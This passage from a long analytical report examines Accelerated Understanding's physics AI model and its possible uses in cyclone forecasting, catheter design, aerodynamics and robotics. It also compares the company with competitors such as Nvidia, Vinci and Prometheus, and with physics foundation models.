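Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that ERA5's cyclones satisfy this equation but FourCastNet's violate it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. A training program could penalise the difference between the two sides, just as it penalises a PDE residual. Anandkumar also proposes checking each ensemble member and discarding the unphysical ones. But the network trained on the full data also violated the equation and still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so this check would have trouble separating good forecasts from bad ones.

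Simulating the missing storms might be a more promising remedy. Accelerated Understanding already generates its training data with solvers, and it could use them to simulate cyclones stronger than any in the record. Since FourCastNet could learn from strong storms in another ocean, it might learn from realistic simulated ones too. Nobody has shown that this works, and the result would depend on how well the solver handled clouds and the sea surface.

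The August 2026 model's capacity would also allow much finer forecasts. A global grid with points 1 kilometre apart and 70 values above each point has about 36 billion numbers, so 5 trillion numbers would cover about 140 moments. A grid that fine can show the ring of violent wind around a cyclone's eye, which ERA5 blurs. But ERA5 cannot supply training data at that resolution, and finer grids may matter less than the founders hope. Google DeepMind's cyclone model achieved leading intensity forecasts from coarse atmospheric data after also training on a database of historical cyclones.

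### Warning of tipping points

Anandkumar's group has also worked on forecasting tipping points, which are changes that push a system into a new state. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) introduced the method, and Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (15 October 2026) presented the research to a wider audience.

The researchers train a recurrent neural operator, which carries information forward from earlier states, only on data from before the tipping point. They then measure how far its forecasts violate a known physical law, such as a conservation law or a PDE. Some violation is normal, so they set the alarm level with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, this means measuring violations on ordinary data held out from training and choosing a level that only, say, 5% exceed. A violation above that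 level in a forecast suggests that the system is about to leave the conditions the network learned.

The method uses the network's weakness outside its training data as a warning. With only approximate knowledge of the physics, it worked on two standard chaotic equations, a climate tipping point in low cloud cover, and an aircraft wing about to stall. The alarm indicates when the old behaviour will end, but a network with no data from the new state predicts poorly what happens there. No one has yet shown that the method can warn of a hurricane like Lee.

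### AI at weather agencies in late 2026

AI forecasts have become part of routine weather prediction, mostly through other models. ECMWF runs its own AI ensemble, AIFS-ENS, operationally alongside the IFS. The six-week version that Snell describes was running experimentally in real time by early December. It gave 17 days' notice of a sudden warming high above the Arctic on 10 November, an event that can affect surface weather for weeks.

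According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company's model can give an extra day of warning for tropical cyclones. The company began releasing the model openly in August.

Conventional methods remain essential. An undated article from UC Santa Cruz about the cyclone experiment says no major service relied on AI alone, and ECMWF still runs its physics-based ensemble. Most AI models also start from an analysis produced by conventional data assimilation, though ECMWF has an experimental system that forecasts directly from observations, which it was bringing into real-time use in November. The training data depends on solvers as well. ERA5's successor will cover more than 75 years, but the first parts are due only towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

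Accelerated Understanding therefore has to beat FourCastNet 3, Google DeepMind's cyclone model and ECMWF's six-week model, as well as the old solvers. All three models are openly available, so a weather agency would pay for another only if it were clearly more accurate. The best opportunity may be in forecasting the intensity of the strongest cyclones, which both the ordinary FourCastNet and its newer rivals still tend to underestimate.

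## Medical devices, aircraft and robots

The evidence for the remaining uses is strongest for catheters, weaker for aircraft and weakest for robots. Researchers designed a catheter with an earlier neural operator, then printed it and tested it with live bacteria. The work closest to aircraft covers simulated cars and simulated flow in a channel. The company has made only a general statement about robots. None of the results below come from the August 2026 model.

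### How bacteria swim up a catheter

A urinary catheter is a tube that drains the bladder. Medical staff place more than 100 million of them a year, according to Scientific American, and about an eighth of users in the US and a quarter in developing countries get a urinary tract infection. The main problem is that bacteria swim up the tube while urine flows out, although Business Standard describes Anandkumar's catheter as a way to reduce the backflow of fluids.

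They can do this because liquid moves slowly near a wall. In a typical catheter 4.4 millimetres wide, the urine's speed rises by up to 2.9 micrometres per second for each micrometre from the wall, according to *Oscillatory surface rheotaxis of swimming E. coli bacteria* (Mathijssen, Figueroa-Morales and colleagues, 2019). Two micrometres from the wall, the urine flows at about 6 micrometres per second. The bacterium *E. coli* swims at about 20 micrometres per second, so it can still move upstream there. In the middle of the tube, the urine flows at more than 2 millimetres per second and would carry it downstream.

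The difference in speed also turns the bacteria, because the liquid moves faster on the side of each bacterium that faces the middle of the tube. The bacterium rotates like a ball rolling downstream along the wall, so one heading towards the wall turns upstream and one heading away from it turns downstream. Bacteria that reach the wall, where the flow is slowest, therefore tend to face upstream.

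In *AI-aided geometric design of anti-infection catheters* (2024), Zhou, Wan and colleagues used simulations to look for a way to stop bacteria swimming upstream in catheters. A coating that kept bacteria 3 micrometres from the wall made almost no difference to how far upstream the leading 1% swam. Triangular obstacles on the wall worked much better. A bacterium that climbs one leaves the wall at the tip, heading towards the middle, so the flow turns it downstream. The liquid also speeds up as it squeezes past the tip, which strengthens the turning effect. Lopsided triangles help even in still liquid, because their slopes direct more bacteria downstream than upstream.

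### The search for the best triangle

The design has four parameters: the triangles' height, base length, tip position and spacing. In a channel 100 micrometres wide, the researchers limited the height to 30 micrometres to avoid clogging. They also kept the triangles more than 50 micrometres apart, because the swirls at the tips weaken each other when they overlap. They aimed to minimise the average distance that bacteria travelled upstream in 500 seconds.

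A conventional program simulated the flow and the paths of the bacteria for 1,000 random designs, which took 10 hours on 50 GPUs. The researchers then trained Geo-FNO, a version of the Fourier neural operator. It maps the irregular channel onto a straight line, applies its Fourier layers there, and maps the predicted distribution of bacteria back to the channel. Its error on 100 test designs was about 4%.

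The network evaluated a design in 0.005 seconds, 120,000 times faster than the simulation, which took 10 minutes. It also allowed inverse design, which took about 1,500 steps and 15 seconds.

The speed-up exaggerates the savings, however. The training simulations used 500 hours of GPU time, whereas 1,500 simulations of 10 minutes each would have used 250, though a search without the network would have needed extra simulations to work out how to change the triangles at each step. The main advantage was that the training simulations could run in parallel, so the whole process took less than a day, while 1,500 consecutive simulations would have taken more than ten days. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used conventional optimisation methods instead.

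The winning triangles were 30 micrometres tall, the maximum allowed, and about 62 micrometres apart, close to the training data's minimum of 60. The researchers' limits therefore determined much of the design.

### What the laboratory tests measured

The team first made flat channels 100 micrometres wide and watched *E. coli* in them under a microscope. Every bacterium they tracked swimming upstream eventually turned back. At flow speeds below 100 micrometres per second, 70 to 80% left the wall at the tip of an obstacle. Bacteria also gathered in the sharp corners, so the researchers rounded the corners. Anandkumar writes that the catheter needed only one set of physical experiments. Strictly speaking, there were two, and the first changed the design, but this is still far less work than printing and testing hundreds of shapes.

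For the second experiment, the researchers enlarged the triangles into rings inside a 3D-printed tube. The study gives the tube's inner diameter as both 1.6 millimetres and 1.6 centimetres, but the 1-millimetre spacing of the rings fits only the smaller figure. One end of the tube sat in a dish of *E. coli*, and a syringe pumped liquid in from the other end. After an hour, the team cut the tube into 2-centimetre pieces, threw away the two end pieces, cultured the liquid from the rest for 24 hours and counted the colonies.

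With no flow, the ringed tube contained about a tenth as many bacteria as a smooth tube at the same positions. At 8.9 millilitres an hour, it contained less than a hundredth as many, which is the hundredfold reduction that Anandkumar cites. Adults produce about 25 to 60 millilitres of urine an hour, but the team chose lower rates because contamination is worse in slow flow.

The exact factor is uncertain. The researchers counted colonies in a twenty-fifth of each plate and multiplied by 25, and they recorded 30,000 when the colonies were too crowded to count. A hundredth of 30,000 corresponds to only 12 counted colonies. The reduction could also be even larger, because plates recorded as 30,000 may have had more colonies than that.

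More importantly, the hundredfold figure compares a tube with rings to one without. The neural operator improved the shape of the rings, and that gain was much smaller. In simulations, the final design was about 20% better than the shapes in the training data, according to the study. Medical Xpress' *Aided by AI, new catheter design helps prevent bacterial infections* (2024) gives a gain of 5% over the initial triangles. The team didn't print a tube with unoptimised rings, so the experiment can't confirm either figure. Most of the improvement probably came from the researchers' insight into how bacteria swim.

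The study was also a laboratory test, not a clinical trial. It used one species of bacteria for one hour, whereas patients often keep a catheter in for days. Bacteria can also form films on a catheter or climb its outer surface, where the rings have no effect. Caltech applied for a patent in March 2023, but only a trial in patients could show whether the design prevents infections.

Zhou and colleagues optimised a flat channel and assumed that the result would carry over to a round tube. A larger model could simulate the tube itself. With a point every 2 micrometres, an 8-centimetre tube has about 20 billion points, well within the August 2026 model's capacity. But Zhou and colleagues also treated bacteria as tiny spheres in their simulations, which a finer grid wouldn't correct.

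Anandkumar's other medical example is lung ultrasound. She writes that neural operators can use the raw signals to estimate how much air the lungs contain, more accurately than doctors who judge the images by eye.

### Airflow over cars and aircraft

Summify lists aerospace among the fields the founders chose for training, but Accelerated Understanding has not published an aircraft result. An aircraft designer mainly needs to know the pressure and friction at every point on the surface, because together they produce lift and drag.

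Air that touches a wing moves with it, and the air's speed relative to the wing rises from zero to nearly its full value across a thin boundary layer. On an airliner this layer is typically a few centimetres thick. To resolve the flow down to the surface, a solver needs its first points about 5 micrometres from it. Engineers therefore use a mesh with tiny cells near the surface and much larger ones elsewhere. The fast Fourier transform needs an evenly spaced grid, and moving the data to one blurs the flow near the surface, where detail matters most.

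Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2023), in *Geometry-Informed Neural Operator for Large-Scale 3D PDEs*, combined two kinds of layer to deal with this. Their network, GINO, starts with an even grid of 64 by 64 by 64 points and records the distance from each point to the nearest part of the surface. Fourier layers then process this grid, so that the shape of the front of a car can affect the pressure at the back. Finally, a graph layer calculates the pressure at any requested point x on the surface from the grid points yᵢ around it:

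p(x) ≈ Σᵢ κ(x, yᵢ) v(yᵢ) μᵢ

Here v(yᵢ) is the Fourier layers' output at a grid point, κ is a learned weight that depends on the two positions, and μᵢ is the share of space the point represents. In the full network, another small step converts the result to pressure. The sum covers all grid points within a fixed distance. If it covered a fixed number of neighbours instead, a finer grid would shrink the region each prediction uses.

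The researchers tested GINO on two sets of cars. The first was a set of Ahmed bodies, simple car-like blocks that engineers use as a standard test, at wind speeds of 10 to 70 metres per second. The second had more realistic cars without mirrors, spoilers or tyres. In each case, the network trained on 500 shapes. The table gives the average error in surface pressure on new shapes.

| Network | Ahmed bodies | More realistic cars |
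|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, data moved to an even grid | 12.6% | 9.4% |
| U-Net, a standard image network, on the same grid | 11.2% | 12.8% |
| GINO | 8.3% | 7.1% |

GINO calculated the drag coefficient, a measure of a shape's air resistance, 26,000 times faster than a solver running on GPUs. This comparison takes accuracy into account, because a solver can stop early if a rough answer is enough. The study also gives a 100,000-fold speed-up for the pressure field, based on the solver's full running time. Each training simulation of an Ahmed body took 7 to 19 hours, so running 500 of them one after another would take between five and thirteen months.

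An error of 8% is small enough to discard poor designs early, but aircraft engineers care about drag differences of 1% or less. GINO's errors are also measured against a solver that approximates the effects of turbulence, so they could be larger compared with a real car. The researchers warn that a trained network works only for one category of shapes.

Aircraft are also harder in other ways. Stretched over an airliner 60 metres long, GINO's grid would have points nearly a metre apart, and much of the wing is thinner than that. The August 2026 model's size would help here, since 5 trillion evenly spaced points in a cube 60 metres wide would lie about 3.5 millimetres apart. This is still far too coarse for the air at the surface, so the model would need either an uneven mesh or a simplified description of that layer. Air over an airliner's wing can also exceed the speed of sound and then slow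 abruptly in a shock wave, where the pressure jumps. Fourier layers tend to smooth out such jumps.

Work on irregular shapes has continued, with *Neural Operator Splitting for Fluid Dynamics in Complex Geometry* appearing in October 2026. *Geometry-Informed Neural Operator Transformer* (2025) uses attention to encode a shape from a cloud of surface points, and its predictions don't depend on the order of the points. *Beyond Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) addresses changes in topology, which happen on a wing when a flap opens a gap. NVIDIA Research's *CFD and engineering design* describes work on predicting the flow around complex car and aerospace shapes across different designs and operating conditions. This is close to what an aircraft maker would want from Accelerated Understanding.

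### Reducing drag by blowing and suction

A neural operator can also help control a flow. Near a wall, turbulence carries fast-moving fluid towards the surface, which increases friction. Blowing a little fluid out through the wall in some places and sucking it in at others can weaken these motions, if a controller chooses the right places and times.

*Physics-informed Neural-operator Predictive Control for Drag Reduction in Turbulent Flows* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks for this task. The first learns from simulated data and the PDE residual to predict how a pattern of blowing and suction will change the flow. The second takes the pressure at the wall as input and outputs a pattern. It trains by testing patterns on the first network and favouring those that reduce the predicted turbulence with little effort. The two networks then control a simulated channel, which supplies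 new data for the next round of training.

The researchers measured the drop in the pressure gradient G needed to keep the fluid moving at the same average rate:

drag reduction = (G without control − G with control) / G without control

The table shows the results for their larger channel at different Reynolds numbers, where a higher number means more turbulent flow. The first two methods need no training.

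| Method | Tested at 3,000 | Tested at 6,000–15,000 | Tested at 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that opposes the motion near the wall | 17.4% | 14.1% | 15.8% |
| Planning ahead with a full solver | 40.3% | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without a flow model | 33.1% | 14.6% | 32.5% |
| Neural operators | 42.1% | 39.0% | 35.1% |
| *Reynolds numbers in training* | *3,000* | *3,000* | *3,000–12,000* |

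The most impressive results are in the middle column. After training only on the calmest flow, the neural operators lost little of their effect in stronger turbulence, while ordinary reinforcement learning lost more than half. With more varied training, the gap between the two methods was smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the PDE residual improved the result by at most 2.2%, so most of the neural operators' advantage must have come from other parts of the design.

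The study's summary reports an improvement of "more than 32%" over earlier methods. This is the relative increase from 29.4% to 39.0%, a difference of 9.6 percentage points. The summary also gives the 39.0% for a Reynolds number of 15,000, although the study's table gives it for the whole range from 6,000 to 15,000.

These results come from a simulated channel with flat walls. The turbulent streaks the controller must weaken are about 100 wall units wide and 500 long, where a wall unit is the natural length scale of the flow at the surface. On an airliner's wing, one unit is about 5 micrometres. The streaks there would be half a millimetre wide, with nearly a million on each square metre, and each would pass a given point in about 30 microseconds. No practical wing has valves that small and fast. The drag figures also leave out the energy the blowing and suction would use.

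### Robots and sudden contact

The company thinks the same AI can power robotics, Dastin reports, but it has not named a type of robot or a task. Caltech's *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar* credits her earlier algorithms with safer flight for autonomous drones. A drone in the air mostly has to deal with airflow, but a robot that handles objects has to predict what happens when it touches them.

Contact follows simple rules that are difficult to learn. Two hard objects push on each other only when the gap between them is zero, and friction keeps them from sliding until the sideways force exceeds a limit. Suppose a robot pushes a 1-kilogram box on a table, and friction can resist up to 4.9 newtons before the box moves and 3.9 newtons afterwards. A steady push of 4.8 newtons doesn't move the box, but a push of 5.0 newtons moves it about half a metre in the first second. A network that smooths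 over this jump might predict a quarter of a metre for a push in between, when the box would actually either stay still or move about half a metre.

Heat and smooth airflow are easier to model than impacts because a small change in the starting conditions usually has a small effect at first, and a few broad waves describe most of the result. The sudden change in speed during an impact contains waves of every length, including the short ones that a Fourier layer discards. The PDE residual is also less useful for impacts, because the usual equations of motion include acceleration, which becomes infinite if an impact is treated as instantaneous.

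Soft objects suit neural operators better. When a cable bends or a piece of fruit is squashed, the deformation is a field that varies through the object, and known PDEs describe it reasonably well. But the robot would have to estimate the object's stiffness and friction from camera and touch data.

Zhao and colleagues' drag controller shows that neural operators can take in measurements, predict the effects of an action and choose the next one, as a robot must. But its task didn't involve collisions between solid objects. A robot also has to react within milliseconds, so it couldn't wait for a model spread across many servers. The August 2026 model might be more useful for designing grippers or simulating training data for a smaller network that runs on the robot itself.

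## Customers, partners and competitors

Accelerated Understanding has not publicly named a customer, an investor or a research partner. Almost everything known about who works with it comes from three interviews the founders gave between August and October 2026.

### Who works with the company

The only possible customers Anandkumar has described are the unnamed chip makers she mentioned in October. She told Business Standard that the company was already working with them on new designs and the hard physics involved, which could mean paid contracts, free trials or joint research. New chips commonly take two years or more to get from concept to production, so any that the August 2026 model helps to design may not be on sale before 2028.

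The company has also received enquiries since the launch, which Summify calls "significant inbound interest", but these are not sales. No energy company has come forward.

Computing providers are the other known group. Anandkumar told Dastin that they had supplied clusters of hardware to develop the model and to run it. She calls these arrangements partnerships, which could mean that the company pays full price, gets a discount or gives up shares in return. The terms matter a good deal to a small company because, at $3 an hour per chip, renting a cluster of 1,000 graphics chips costs about $26 million a year.

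Anandkumar declined to discuss funding, and Nvidia did not reply when Dastin asked whether it was backing the company. By Anandkumar's account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, initially encouraged her to pursue the idea, and he presented her work on neural operators at Nvidia's annual conference in 2021, though this does not show that Nvidia has invested.

Articles about the company mention several well-known institutions because of Anandkumar's career, but these connections don't make them partners of Accelerated Understanding. Her Caltech page lists posts at Amazon Web Services from 2016 to 2018 and at Nvidia from 2018 to 2023, so both jobs ended before the company began. The European weather centre ran FourCastNet. Kumar reports that Anandkumar joined the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in March 2026, which is a personal appointment.

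Caltech is a harder case because Anandkumar still works there. Her university group keeps publishing research on neural operators, and readers can easily mistake its results for the company's. The university also applied for the patent on the anti-infection catheter, so the company would presumably need a licence to sell that design.

NVIDIA's *AI-Aided Engineering* lists NeuralOperator, an open-source library for building and training neural operators. Using the same technology doesn't imply a partnership with Accelerated Understanding, since its competitors can start from the same code.

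### Selling to companies with secret designs

A chip maker has to provide the layout, materials and power map of a product that may be years from launch to get a temperature prediction. The predicted temperature map is also sensitive because it shows where the busiest circuits are. A supplier of simulation software therefore usually signs a non-disclosure agreement that covers the customer's data, and often the results too.

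Customers also worry about what happens to their data afterwards. If a supplier trained its general model on one chip maker's designs, traces of them could show up in its predictions for a rival. Suppliers can avoid this by generating their own training data. *AI 助攻晶片設計邁向新界限 物理學 AI 加速模擬流程* (葉, 2026) reports that Vinci, which sells AI for chip simulation, does this and installs its model behind the customer's firewall. Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that uses AI to design chips, also relies on synthetic data. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* reports that the company keeps customers' data private and separate, even though customers are willing to share it.

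Accelerated Understanding is well placed here because it already uses solvers to make its training data. Its largest queries would be more difficult because each one needs hundreds of chips at once. A large manufacturer could set aside that many chips behind its own firewall, but a smaller one would have to send its design to an outside data centre or use smaller queries.

Before buying, a customer will normally want to see the software work on its own designs. In Pulse 2.0's *Vinci*, Hardik Kabaria, Vinci's chief executive, describes mapping out customers' existing workflows and showing them results side by side with those of the tools they trust. Trying the software on a customer's own designs can be a very good test. For example, a chip maker could choose an old product whose temperatures it has already measured and ask the supplier to predict them without seeing the measurements.

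Outsiders may not learn of poor results, because the results of such a test belong to the two companies and neither has much reason to publish a bad one. Suppose ten chip makers try a model, and its average error is below one degree in two of the trials and about five degrees in the other eight. A press release about only the two good trials would be accurate but misleading.

Outsiders can still learn something from customers' behaviour. If a chip maker agreed to be named as a customer, or renewed its contract after a year, it would probably have found the model useful. But it might value the model's speed more than its accuracy, and its engineers might still check every important prediction with a solver.

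The company has published no accuracy figures, and confidentiality doesn't explain why. The company could report results from its own simulations or from a public benchmark such as OpenTherm, and those results would not reveal the network's architecture.

### Three competitors

Nvidia, Vinci and the Bezos-backed Prometheus all want to sell physics AI to engineers, but they have made very different amounts of information public.

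| Company | What it is building | Status | Industrial users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Understanding | One physics model for many industries | Unveiled in August 2026 | Chip makers, unnamed |
| Nvidia | Apollo, a family of physics models that other companies adapt | Announced in November 2025 | Applied Materials, Cadence, KLA, Lam Research, Siemens, Synopsys and others |
| Vinci | Simulation of heat and warping in chips | Two products available | About 14 semiconductor companies |
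| Prometheus | Software that automates engineering and manufacture | Few details as of June 2026 | None named as of June 2026 |

### Nvidia's Apollo models

The fields that Nvidia's Apollo covers overlap heavily with the founders' plans. In Nvidia's announcement, *One Giant Leap for AI Physics*, Costa lists heat in electronics, lithography, weather, fusion and the flow of air around cars and aircraft. The main items in the founders' plans missing from that list are underground exploration and robots. Nvidia describes Apollo as a family of models rather than a single one, and the models draw on neural operators, Transformers and diffusion methods.

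Nvidia provides pretrained networks and example workflows, and other companies continue the training on their own data. Because the models are open, engineers can adapt them on their company's own computers, which avoids much of the confidentiality problem. Outsiders can also run any test they like on the models without asking Nvidia.

Nvidia's subheading describes nine companies as "adopting" the models, but the text underneath says only that they intend to use them. KLA, which makes inspection equipment for chip factories, "will explore" them. Lam Research was already working with Nvidia on faster simulation of the plasma reactors used for etching and deposition. Apollo was still "coming soon", so the speed-ups in the announcement came from other Nvidia software and hardware.

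The largest speed-up is Synopsys's, at up to 500 times for fluid simulation. A conventional solver begins with a guess at the flow and improves it over many rounds. Synopsys uses a learned model to supply a better first guess, so the solver needs fewer rounds, and runs the solver on graphics chips. The 500 figure combines both gains. If, for example, the graphics chips alone made the solver 50 times faster, the learned model would account for only a factor of 10. The method is attractive because the solver still produces the final answer, so a poor guess mostly just slows the solver down.

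Applied Materials' 35-fold speed-up, mentioned earlier in connection with chip manufacture, comes from graphics chips and does not measure AI at all.

Cadence's project is closer to what Accelerated Understanding might sell to an aircraft maker. Cadence used a conventional solver to run thousands of detailed simulations of the changing flow around a whole aircraft, then trained a model on the results and demonstrated a version that responds in real time. Northrop Grumman did something similar for spacecraft thruster nozzles with the simulation company Luminary Cloud, and expects its engineers to explore thousands of designs with the model.

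Costa gives no error figures for any of these projects, so Nvidia's announcement does little to show how accurate its physics AI is. Nvidia has still done much more than Accelerated Understanding to show who is interested in its physics AI.

Nvidia can also afford to give its models away, since it makes its money from the chips that run them. If the unnamed computing providers use Nvidia hardware, as most providers do, Nvidia profits from Accelerated Understanding's work too. To get customers to pay, the start-up has to offer something clearly better than a free model they can adapt themselves.

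### Vinci and chip simulation

Vinci is the most direct competitor in chip design. Its first product dealt with heat, and in February 2026 the company announced a second, which predicts how a chip or package warps as its materials expand by different amounts. None of the published surrogates for chip temperature described earlier predicts warping.

Gayton describes the system as a foundation model combined with physics kernels, routines that carry out physical calculations directly. SemiWiki calls it deterministic, meaning the same design always gives the same result. According to 葉, the system reads an engineer's existing design files and builds the simulation largely automatically, so customers can keep their other tools. This is a practical advantage over a general model that an engineer would first have to connect to a chip-design program.

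Vinci gives several speed figures, and they don't measure the same thing:

- The company's launch statement, in which Vinci also announced $46 million in funding, promises thousands of verified simulations "in hours, not weeks". A week is 168 times as long as an hour.
- SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Kabaria on simulations that take seconds instead of days, and a day is 86,400 times as long as a second.
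- Electronic Design's *AI Accelerates Physics Simulations* (2026) gives a factor of 1,000.
- According to Albertson (2026), in *Simulation gets faster with Vinci4D’s physics-driven AI*, engineers can test design changes in a day.

The last of these is probably the most useful to a chip maker, because a day of an engineer's time includes preparing the design and studying the result as well as running the model.

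Vinci told SiliconANGLE that its software had matched or beaten the accuracy of traditional simulation methods in every evaluation against finite-element tools. A match is easy to check, but showing that the software is more accurate requires a more reliable reference, such as a much finer simulation or temperatures measured on a real chip. This is the most relevant accuracy claim from any of the three competitors, but it comes from the company selling the software, and an outside engineer would need the individual results to judge it.

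Kabaria also says that Vinci keeps full accuracy for nanometre-scale parts on centimetre-scale chips, where conventional tools have to simplify. With a point every 10 nanometres, one flat layer of a chip one centimetre square has a trillion points, so Accelerated Understanding's 5-trillion-point query would cover five such layers. The two companies are therefore targeting the same very detailed problems, though Vinci may not represent every part of the chip that finely.

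Electronics For You's *Startup Building an AI Copilot for Physics* reports that Vinci has around 14 semiconductor companies as customers and about 60 employees. Vinci raised $250 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, in a round led by Advent, Temasek and Xora (Dina, 2026, *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*). It plans to use the money to add electromagnetism and fluid flow to the one kind of physics it started with, and to move into cars and aerospace. Accelerated Understanding started with many kinds of physics and now has to prove itself in one.

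### Prometheus and the engineer's whole job

Project Prometheus, now usually called Prometheus, has the broadest aim of the three. It wants to build an "artificial general engineer", software that can automate the design and manufacture of products from jet engines to drug compounds. A physics model would be only one part of that software, which would also have to choose materials, compare costs and plan how a factory makes each part.

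Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $41 billion, according to NDTV, from Bezos and investors including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. That is 48 times as much as Vinci raised in October. At the time, Prometheus had 150 employees in San Francisco, London and Zurich and gave few specifics about its technology. Outsiders have no product or test result to examine, so they cannot yet compare its technology with the August 2026 model.

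PhysicsX, a London company founded by former Formula 1 engineers, sells AI simulation of stress and airflow to aerospace and defence companies. NDTV reports a $300 million funding round at a valuation of $2.4 billion. PhysicsX is among the companies that plan to build on Nvidia's Apollo, so some of Nvidia's users will themselves compete with Accelerated Understanding.

The founders of Accelerated Understanding could have joined Prometheus instead of competing with it. The offer letter that Dastin saw would have made Anandkumar the public face of Prometheus, a board member and the owner of its scientific vision, with Jenik as a board observer. Besides the stake of up to 35%, they would have shared a salary of $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months. The letter outlined more than $2 billion in capital for the new company. By continuing on their own, they kept control of their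 approach but gave up a budget that would have paid for a lot of solver time and computing hardware.

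## Whether one model can serve every field

Anandkumar told Dastin that a single AI can handle any physics query and replace the "brittle and bespoke" mathematical models that businesses now need for each kind of problem. Accelerated Understanding's list of uses depends on this claim. If it is true, training the model on chips could also improve its predictions for oil reservoirs and aircraft. Otherwise, the company has to beat the specialists in each market separately.

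Several research groups have built physics foundation models, which are single networks trained on many kinds of physics, and public tests of them have had mixed results. Training in one field often helps in a closely related one, but it can also make a network perform worse.

### What different fields have in common

Much of physics consists of keeping accounts. If q is the amount of something per unit of volume, such as energy or mass, then

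∂q/∂t + ∇·F = S

Here F is the flow of q from place to place and S is the rate at which sources add it. The amount of q in any small region changes by what flows in, minus what flows out, plus what sources add. The equation holds for heat in a chip, water in rock and air over a wing. F and S differ between fields, but the same forms recur. In diffusion, q spreads from high to low values, so F = −D∇q, where D sets how fast it spreads. In advection, a moving fluid carries q along at velocity v, so F = qv.

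A network trained on several fields could learn diffusion and advection once and use them in each field. It would see more examples of both than a model trained on a single field, so it could do better in every field. According to Summify, the shared principles the founders have in mind are conservation of energy, causality (the future can't affect the past) and object permanence.

Anandkumar also expects such a model to combine the parts in new ways, as a speaker combines familiar words into a new sentence. In a liquid-cooled chip, for example, heat diffuses through the silicon and the liquid then carries it away. *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (2026) tested a small part of this idea by using a separate network for advection. Training on incompressible flow was faster when it started from the weights learned on compressible flow, and the reverse also worked, though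 this was an easy case because both are fluids.

### The founders' own comparison

According to Summify, the founders say one large model trained on several areas of physics did better than separate, equally large models for each area. The areas they chose include semiconductors, energy and aerospace. The company has not published the size of the improvement, how it measured error, or how much data and computing each model received.

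Those details matter because equal size alone doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose each of three fields has 10,000 solved examples and every network goes through its data ten times. Each specialist processes 100,000 examples during training and the shared model processes 300,000, so the shared model gets three times the data and computing. It might win only because it trained for longer. A very large network can also memorise 10,000 examples instead of learning the rule behind them, and extra data of almost any kind might make that less likely.

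Extra training data can be useful even if it doesn't contain the right physics. *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range* (Shipps, 2026) describes GeoPT, a method from MIT and Tsinghua University. Its developers first trained networks on 1.3 million artificial examples in which tiny particles move until they stick to a three-dimensional object. Air and water don't behave like that, but the networks then needed up to 60% fewer solved examples to learn how real forces act on vehicles, presumably because they had already learned about shapes.

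A chip maker would want to see the shared model compared with a specialist trained on 30,000 chip examples, which the company could have produced in the same solver time if it had produced no others. That specialist might beat the shared model on chips. But the three specialists together have three times as many weights as the shared model, so a shared model that only matched them would still reduce the total number of weights needed.

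### Walrus and the General Physics Transformer

Polymathic AI, a research collaboration supported by the Simons Foundation, released the physics foundation model Walrus in 2025. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* describes Walrus's training data, a collection called the Well, as 15 terabytes of simulations covering 19 scenarios, from merging neutron stars to sound waves. Tompa (2026), in *Building an AI That Understands the Universe*, counts "63 different fields of science" in the collection, but the number almost certainly refers to physical fields, which are quantities such as density, velocity and pressure.

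The case for Walrus is much like the founders'. Shirley Ho, who leads Polymathic AI, compares it to learning an eighth language after seven others. Michael McCabe, Walrus's lead developer, makes the more practical point that physics new to one field may be routine in another. Tompa reports, without giving figures, that Walrus makes better long-term predictions and runs more efficiently than earlier fluid models.

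All 19 scenarios involve fluids or systems that behave like them. Polymathic AI believes strongly in transfer between fields, but it still builds separate models for other subjects, including one for astronomical images and spectra and one for biological molecules.

Wiesner, Gray and colleagues built the General Physics Transformer with a similar aim and tested it on systems that were not in its training data. They trained it on 1.8 terabytes of simulations from seven datasets, including shock waves, heated gas flowing past obstacles, and water displacing air in tiny pores (*Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, 2025). The largest version has 385 million parameters.

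Nobody tells the network which equation applies. It receives four successive snapshots of a system and has to work out the rules from the way they change. Two snapshots are much better than one, because a single picture of a fluid doesn't show where the fluid is going. The network estimates how fast each quantity is changing at every point, and a simple solver step produces the next snapshot:

next state = current state + Δt × estimated rate of change

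During training, the researchers varied the time between snapshots and rescaled each dataset separately, so that the network couldn't rely on fixed units.

An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage of up to 29 times over specialised architectures. The current version reports a squared error more than 7 times smaller than that of other multi-physics models, which makes the typical error about 2.6 times smaller. The comparison models were three networks designed for many kinds of physics and a standard image network, all trained on the same data. This makes the comparison between designs fair, but it doesn't show whether a general model beats a specialised one.

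The closest competitor was DPOT, which Anandkumar co-authored in 2024. It did seven times worse on this measure overall, though the General Physics Transformer did not keep its lead on the shock waves. Errors also grew as each network made new predictions from its earlier ones, and over 24 steps another model, Poseidon, did slightly better than the General Physics Transformer. Wiesner and colleagues say that none of the networks could replace a numerical solver.

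#### Transformers on small grids

Walrus, Poseidon and the General Physics Transformer all use versions of the Transformer, which the founders reject for very large problems. The published tests don't contradict the founders, because the inputs are much smaller. The General Physics Transformer takes four snapshots of 256 by 128 points, with five quantities at each point, or about 655,000 numbers, and it merges neighbouring points into patches before comparing them. A 5-trillion-number query is nearly 8 million times larger. The model is also limited to two dimensions and a fixed grid.

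Anandkumar's objection does not rule out attention, which she counts among the operations that can make up a neural operator. She also lists the Transformer neural operator as one type of neural operator. Masliaev, Markov and colleagues (2025) used networks of this kind in *Towards Universal Neural Operators through Multiphysics Pretraining* and found that what the networks learned from several equations carried over to new parameters and new variables.

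### A new case and new physics

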